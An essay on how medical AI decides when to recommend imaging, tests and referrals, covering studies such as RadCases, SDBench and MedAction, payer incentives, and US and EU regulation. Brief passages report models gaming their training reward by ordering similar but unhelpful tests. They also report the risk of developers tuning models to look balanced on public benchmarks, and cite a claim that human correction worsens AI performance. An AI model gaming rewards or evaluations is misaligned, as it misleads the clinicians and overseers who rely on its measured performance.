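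Now suppose the model includes questions about red flags, and that 90% of patients with a serious cause have at least one, compared with 20% of the others. The risk is about 6% for patients who report a red flag and 0.2% for those who don't. At the same threshold, the model now recommends about 210 scans instead of 1,000 and misses one or two serious cases. This is an improvement at a 1% threshold, where one missed case counts as much as 99 needless scans. The questions reduced scans by improving discrimination, without raising the threshold.

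Getting models to ask good questions is hard. Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues (2024) built a test called MediQ by hiding some of the facts in medical exam questions and letting models ask for them. Simply telling the models to ask questions made their answers worse. Adding a separate step to estimate whether the model was confident enough to answer improved accuracy, but the models still did better when given all the facts.

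Patients may not answer questions fully, as the Oxford study of public users found. Questions can also delay urgent care. A man with crushing chest pain should hear at once that he needs an ambulance, because no likely answer would change that advice. As with tests, a question is worth asking only if an answer could move the patient across the threshold.

### Tying a model to the Appropriateness Criteria

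For imaging, the American College of Radiology's panels have already graded how well different scans suit different patients, so a system can use their thresholds. In *Evaluating acute image ordering for real-world patient cases via language model alignment*, Yao, Chae and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match patients to the panels' criteria and tested it on RadCases, a collection of 1,599 one-line patient summaries. Given a summary such as "40-year-old woman with three days of low back pain", the model chooses the best match from 224 guideline topics. An ordinary program then looks up that topic and returns the appropriate scans, or "none".

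When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose imaging directly, it often ordered unnecessary scans and sometimes left out ones the patient needed. Having it choose a topic instead, which then determined the imaging, reduced both errors and improved imaging accuracy by at least 40% on each of the five groups of cases. Small mistakes in choosing the topic often do no harm. For example, choosing "penetrating torso trauma" instead of "major blunt trauma" still leads to the same set of X-rays.

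The researchers then compared two models' choices with the scans that clinicians had ordered for 117 real emergency admissions. Two radiologists and two medical students agreed on the right answers.

| Result | Clinicians | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the chosen scans | 39.3% | 58.0% | 61.5% |
| Needed no imaging but got some | 7.8% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| Needed imaging but got none | 6.0% | 3.4% | 6.0% |
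| Scans per patient | 1.41 | 1.83 | 1.54 |

The two error rates look low because they are shares of all the patients. The published scores imply that only about 11 patients needed no imaging. Claude recommended a scan for 8 of them, and the clinicians had scanned 9. People ill enough to be admitted nearly always need a scan, so this sample is a poor test of over-imaging. The second row also leaves out unnecessary extra scans for patients who did need one, and Claude ordered the most scans per patient.

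The miss rates also depend on the study design. In their 2024 version, Yao and colleagues let the models suggest up to three scans for each of 141 patients. With that limit, Claude missed 13.7% of needed imaging and Llama missed 22.2%.

The system also helped people choose imaging studies. Twenty-three medical students and seven resident physicians worked through 50 simulated cases at about one a minute, choosing from 1,150 imaging studies. They were right 15.8% of the time without the model's suggestions and 25.0% of the time with them. Their rates of unnecessary and missed imaging did not clearly change, so the suggestions seem to have improved their choice of scan more than their decision about whether to order one.

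For over-imaging, a weakness in the design matters more than any of these results. A guideline topic usually covers several situations with different grades, but the researchers kept only one per topic. For a suspected clot in the lungs, they kept the high-risk situation, for which the criteria recommend a scan. Their program would therefore recommend a scan for everyone with a suspected clot, including patients with low or intermediate risk and a negative D-dimer blood test, for whom the criteria advise against imaging.

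Low back pain shows the problem even more clearly. The criteria advise no scan for the woman with three days of pain and an MRI for someone with suspected cauda equina syndrome, but both fall under the same topic, so a program with one answer per topic has to treat them alike. A usable system would need to match the patient to a row within the topic, and that step takes most of the clinical judgement.

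### A system trained on the panels' reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (Tziakouri and Menolascina, October 2025) describes a system that works at this finer level. It takes a condition, a specific situation and a procedure, and predicts which of the three ACR grades applies.

The researchers trained a small model by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers and learns from their scores. An answer earned the main reward only if its grade was right, and the reward was larger if its reasoning resembled the panel's published reasoning. The data covered about 1,800 combinations from 30 of the 257 topics.

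| Model | Macro-F1, familiar conditions | Macro-F1, four new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, rewarded for reasoning | 51.6% | 44.5% |
| Same small model, trained to copy the grades | 36.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, without special training | 47.0% | 51.7% |

The trained model did better than one about 50 times its size on familiar conditions but worse on new ones. A score near 50% is too low for ordering scans automatically, and it doesn't show whether most of the errors were needless scans or missed ones.

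The mix of training examples can make a model restrained without anyone choosing that. About 64% of the examples used to train the model that copied grades were "usually not appropriate", so it learned to give that answer most of the time.

### When no guideline fits

The ACR criteria don't cover every complaint. Yao and colleagues excluded 719 of their initial 2,513 cases (29%) because the criteria gave no guidance on them. A hospital can't exclude such patients, and if its system has to choose from a fixed list of topics, it will pick the nearest one and may recommend a scan meant for a different problem.

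Tziakouri and Menolascina's system first converts the doctor's note into a standard diagnosis code, which it got right about 80% of the time in tests. If the code matches no ACR topic, the system searches the medical research database PubMed, filters the studies by quality, and uses the trained model to grade the scan from their abstracts.

The researchers tested this on the four new conditions using weighted F1, a score that gives common grades more influence. The model scored 63.3% with the ACR's own references and 55.0% with the studies that the system found for itself. A program that always answered "usually not appropriate" would score about 50% if these conditions had the same mix of grades as the training data. All four conditions came from the ACR criteria because the researchers needed official grades to score against, which made the test easier than a real gap in the guidelines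 would be.

For now, it is probably better for the model to report that no guideline applies and pass the case to a radiologist. Yao and colleagues suggest having the model check whether any topic fits before it chooses one.

### Weighing a test's price against its information

Guidelines mostly grade one decision at a time, but a diagnosis can take several tests, and each result changes how useful the next one would be. A test is worth ordering if

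chance that the result changes the plan × benefit of that change > price of the test

where the price includes discomfort and delay as well as money.

The order of tests matters too. Suppose a $50 blood test and a $1,000 scan can both help find a disease. Ordering both for everyone costs $1,050 per patient. If the doctor orders the blood test first and scans only the 20% with an abnormal result, the average cost falls to $250, but a sick patient with a normal blood test never gets the scan.

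*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) introduced SDBench, a test of this skill that uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or model starts with a short summary and must ask for everything else. Another model reveals only the findings requested, and SDBench adds up the price of the visits and tests.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them, and the third argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work.

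| Who diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, within a budget | 80% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 86% | $7,184 |

The same o3 model reached about the same accuracy for less than a third of the cost when it had to justify each test. This suggests that much of its original spending did little to improve accuracy.

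The physicians got their score working without colleagues, search engines or AI on some of the most unusual cases in medicine. Every patient in SDBench also had a disease to find, so the test can't show whether MAI-DxO would avoid ordering unnecessary tests for a healthy person. The models in the *NEJM AI* study did worst at this, adding tests for patients whose physicians had ordered none. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

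Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedAction*, tried to improve test ordering by training the model itself. They turned 2,896 published case reports into simulated patients. The model receives the complaint and examination findings, orders tests over up to eight rounds and updates its diagnosis after each result. If the original report didn't mention a test, the simulator marks it as unavailable.

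Training a small model on good examples from these simulations reduced its share of redundant tests. In a blinded review of 100 cases, a clinician judged 18.4% of its tests redundant, compared with 49.1% before training and 35.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini.

A later extension used reinforcement learning on a larger model. The model received its main reward for a correct diagnosis, and a smaller one for a test if the test appeared in the case report and the model's leading diagnosis was no further from the truth after the result. The researchers then priced the tests for 100 cases of rare disease at US Medicare rates, so the costs can't be compared directly with SDBench's.

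| Model | Correct | Average cost of tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, before training | 46% | $841 |
| o3-mini | 62% | $1,162 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, after MedAction training | 70% | $1,011 |

The trained model was cheaper and more accurate than o3-mini. It spent $170 more per case than it did before training and got 24 more diagnoses right per 100, or about $700 for each extra correct diagnosis.

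The reward did not include price, so any savings came from choosing more useful tests and avoiding repeats. The instructions may also have helped by stating that two to four tests are usually enough. That is also a threshold, although it looks like ordinary advice. About 60% of the trained model's tests still moved its leading diagnosis neither closer to the correct one nor further from it.

Without a training term that encouraged variety, the model began ordering the same common panels for every patient, which resembles the behaviour of the models in the *NEJM AI* study. When Hsu and colleagues gave partial credit for tests that resembled those in the case report, the model learned to order similar tests that didn't help with the diagnosis.

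Dvir Aran, who led the *NEJM AI* study, told Stanford Health Policy that the next advance should be "systems that know what is enough". A developer could train for this directly by subtracting the price of tests from the reward, but would have to decide how many dollars a correct diagnosis is worth. In SDBench, moving from the budgeted MAI-DxO to the most accurate version costs about $85,000 per extra correct diagnosis. Better engineering can reduce that figure, but someone still has to decide whether the extra diagnosis is worth the money.

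### Who gains from more care, and who gains from less

Owens and Bettelheim see a huge question about whose interests medical AI tools serve. The answer depends partly on how the organisation paying for the tool makes its money.

Under fee-for-service payment, a hospital or doctor receives a separate fee for each visit, test and scan. An extra MRI brings in revenue even if it doesn't help the patient, particularly when the hospital already owns the scanner. A model that readily recommends referrals and scans would therefore raise the hospital's income even if no manager asked for it to do so.

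There is good evidence that financial incentives affect doctors' referrals. The US Government Accountability Office (2012) studied doctors who began referring patients to imaging services in which they had a financial interest. Their average number of MRI referrals rose by 67% in two years, while the average fell among doctors whose arrangements did not change. The doctors who began self-referring may have bought scanners because they expected to need them more, but patients' needs alone can't easily explain such a large increase.

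An insurer that has already collected its premiums keeps more money when patients use less care. The lawsuits over nH Predict allege that UnitedHealth used the software to end care too soon. This incentive is limited because US law generally requires health insurers to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on care and quality improvement, and because, over several years, higher medical spending can justify higher premiums. A hospital group that receives a fixed sum per patient has a similar incentive to prefer less care.

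Software companies can also have a direct stake. In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which technology companies help review requests for certain treatments that are prone to overuse. Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, so they earn more when patients receive fewer of these treatments. The pilot has safeguards, including review by a clinician before a request is refused.

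These incentives make it risky to let a single payer or provider set a threshold in private. A hospital could call a profitable setting cautious, and an insurer could call its own profitable setting evidence-based.

### Patients, clinicians and public bodies

The patient has the best claim to decide how much each outcome matters to her. One person would accept a colonoscopy if the chance of cancer were 1%, and another would refuse one at 10%. A model could collect these preferences before it recommends anything. But a patient who needs a scan can't reasonably decide how much another person's wait for the same scanner should count, and she may be too ill or frightened to weigh small probabilities.

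Her clinician can adapt the decision to her and check whether she will be able to return. But clinicians' thresholds vary widely, and some people doubt that clinicians should have the last word. Medical Economics reports that Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that AI already surpasses physicians at selecting tests within a budget, and that humans who try to correct its errors are likely to make its performance worse. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who invests in medical AI. The claim about budgets fits SDBench much better than the more ordinary visits in the *NEJM AI* study.

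A public body can consider the people waiting as well as the patient being seen. NICE did this when its guideline group chose a 3% risk of cancer as the threshold for urgent referral. The threshold is public, so anyone can object to it. But a national threshold can't account for one patient's wishes or one hospital's queue.

In practice, the developer usually sets the threshold, because most people never change a default. The developer may do this unintentionally. Yamin and colleagues found that a model's implied weighting of the two errors changed with its reasoning setting, which developers presumably adjust for speed and cost.

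### One safety-first default or local thresholds

The case for a single default that escalates readily is strongest when a patient uses a chatbot on her own. The developer doesn't know whether she has a doctor, how far away the hospital is or whether she will notice if she gets worse. If she has early cauda equina syndrome, a missed referral could leave her permanently disabled. A uniform default is also easier to test, and it prevents an insurer from quietly raising the threshold for its own customers.

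Thresholds should be chosen locally because, as the arithmetic for systems A and B showed, a setting that suits a specialist clinic can do more harm than good in a general practice. For the same reason, no single threshold can be right in both Boston and rural Nigeria.

The term "safety-first" also implies that escalation is the safe choice. A developer who set a low threshold for every condition would protect patients from missed illness but expose them to the harms of needless care.

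The two positions are easier to reconcile for some conditions than for others. For stroke, meningitis or cauda equina syndrome, delay does so much damage that the threshold should be low almost everywhere, and there is a good argument for a minimum standard that no hospital or insurer can weaken. That standard would also need to limit false alarms, since otherwise a system could meet it by sending everyone to hospital. For a small thyroid nodule or new back pain without red flags, the right threshold depends much more on the patient and the place.

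### What US and European regulators require

Neither US nor EU law sets a general threshold for recommending care. The rules in both mostly depend on what the software is for and whether a person can check it.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) rules for medical devices. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

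- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA revised its guidance in January 2026. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A tool that advises a doctor to order an MRI could therefore reach clinics without the FDA examining how often it recommends unnecessary scans or fails to recommend needed ones.

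The fourth condition depends on clinicians being able to spot a bad recommendation when they see the reasons for it. The dermatology experiment with CORA gives reason to doubt that they can, since convincing citations led most physicians who had been right to accept the system's wrong answer.

Software that advises patients does not qualify for this exemption. Whether it counts as a device still depends largely on what its maker intends it to do, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment. A patient deciding whether to go to hospital may not notice the distinction.

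The European Union starts from a stricter position. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in class IIa or higher, which requires an independent body to assess it. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. The EU's AI Act treats many of these devices as high-risk and separately lists systems for triaging emergency patients. Developers will have to state how accurate their high-risk systems are and design them for human oversight, but an amendment has postponed those duties. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed loosening the rules for medical devices. Even the full requirements would not specify how many needless referrals are acceptable for each emergency found.

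A 2014 US law tried to influence scanning more directly by requiring clinicians to consult approved software, based on criteria like the ACR's, before ordering advanced imaging for Medicare patients. Medicare never refused payment under the programme, and paused it in 2024 after years of trouble making it work with the claims system.

US rules are stricter about using software to withhold care than to recommend it. Medicare told private insurers in 2024 that an algorithm may assist with a coverage decision, but the decision must rest on the individual patient's circumstances. No similar rule requires a hospital to justify software that recommends too much care.

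### Publishing the default operating point

Developers could at least report where their models' thresholds lie. A company would publish how often its model recommends too much and too little on a standard set of cases, at each true level of urgency, with separate figures for imaging and specialist referral. A hospital could then see, for example, that one product recommends a scan for 40% of well patients and another for 10%, and choose the one that suits its patients.

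The idea has precedents. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a short document to accompany each machine-learning model that would include any decision threshold and the reason for choosing it. Since January 2025, US rules have required makers of certified electronic health record systems to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including how well those tools perform. In December 2025, the US health department proposed dropping this requirement.

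A language model is harder to describe than a conventional risk score, because its operating point changes with the wording of the question, the answer format and the reasoning setting. A single pair of error rates could mislead a hospital that uses the model under different conditions. The report would have to state those conditions, include both patients' messages and doctors' notes, and repeat the test after each update. The test cases would also need to stay private, since a developer could otherwise tune a model to look balanced on them.

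Publication would let patients, insurers and regulators see what a hospital had chosen, but the hospital could still buy the product that earns it the most money.
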